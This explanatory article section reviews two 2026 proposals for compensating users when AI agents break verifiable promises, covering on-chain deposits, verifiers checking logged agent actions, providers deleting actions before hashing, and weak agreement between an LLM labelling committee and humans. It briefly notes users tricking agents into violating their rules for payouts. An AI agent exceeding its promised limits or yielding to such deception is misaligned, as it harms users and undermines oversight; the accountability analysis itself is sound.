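AgentValve limits losses but doesn't repay anyone. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) propose a way to compensate users afterwards. An agent's provider makes a promise that a program can check, for example that the agent will pay only merchants on a list. The provider locks ether in a contract, and a user whose agent breaks the promise receives a fixed payout.

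The reserve is closer to a security deposit than to ordinary insurance, because the provider has to fund it and other providers don't pay premiums that would spread the risk. Anyone else may also add money to it. A user posts a small bond with each claim, and the provider receives the bond if the claim fails.

An independent verifier, whom both sides have to trust, decides the claim by running the promised check on a record of the agent's actions. The provider stores this record and regularly publishes hashes of it on the blockchain, so the verifier can detect later changes. If the provider doesn't hand over the record within three days, the user wins.

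But the provider can still delete an action before publishing the hash. In a test on Base, a claim failed because of such a deletion. A similar claim succeeded when the user had a signed checkpoint, which is an earlier fingerprint of the record. The shortened record no longer matched it.

#### How well the decisions matched human judges

Hua and colleagues tested the checks on recorded runs from three benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for AI agents). In the first version of their paper, the checks found a violation in 42.2 per cent of the 696 runs that contained one, and wrongly flagged 5.8 per cent of the clean runs. They estimated that better records, for example of what the user had approved, would raise detection to 83 per cent. In a later revision, detection was 63.6 per cent, or 79.8 per cent with added records, with slightly more false alarms.

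These figures do not directly measure how well the verdicts match human judgement. On two of the benchmarks, a committee of three language models decided which runs contained violations, and two people labelled only 30 runs from each. The first version reports that the committee agreed with the majority of all five labellers on 29 of the 30 runs from one benchmark and all 30 from the other. This is weak evidence that the committee matches human judgement, because the models held three of the five votes and formed the majority whenever all three agreed.

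The revision compares the committee with the humans alone. On ClawsBench, a set of simulated office tasks, the committee and the humans agreed on 24 of 30 runs. Most runs were clean, so much of this agreement could be chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.14. The committee found one of the five violations the humans found. The two humans agreed with each other on 27 runs, with a kappa of 0.52. Detection rates that rely on the committee's labels are therefore uncertain, at least for this kind of task.

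#### How much a claim would pay

The payout is fixed in advance, whatever the user loses. In one of Hua and colleagues' examples, the provider deposits 1 ether and promises 0.1 ether per violation. At $2,498 per ether, each claim pays about $250, and ten claims use up the deposit. They argue that a promise about recipients and amounts could have covered the theft from Grok's wallet. But $250 would have been a tiny fraction of the $174,000 stolen, and the wallet had no responsible owner to file a claim.

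Larger payouts also give users a reason to trick the agent into breaking its promise so they can collect the money. Hua and colleagues accept this risk because an agent should follow its rules even when its user tries to deceive it. A provider whose agent is easy to deceive will probably keep payouts small, which leaves honest users with most of their losses.

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) instead ties the payment to the damage. The agent's operator or an outside guarantor posts a bond. After a failure, software first tries to repair the damage, for example by restoring a deleted database. A formula then sets the payment for any remaining damage, up to a cap. Others can challenge the claim during a set period, and arbitrators decide disputed cases.

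In simulations, this roughly halved uncompensated harm compared with repair alone, but losses rose about fivefold when nobody challenged inflated claims. More importantly for DeFi, Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude irreversible transfers, so their bond would not cover stolen tokens.

Evidence is less of a problem for on-chain trades, because the blockchain keeps a record that the provider cannot delete. But if a provider promises that its agent will never sell more than 3 per cent below an oracle's price, a smart account can usually enforce that itself with a post-condition, which prevents the loss. A deposit is more useful for promises that the account cannot enforce, such as a promise to keep the agent's key secret.
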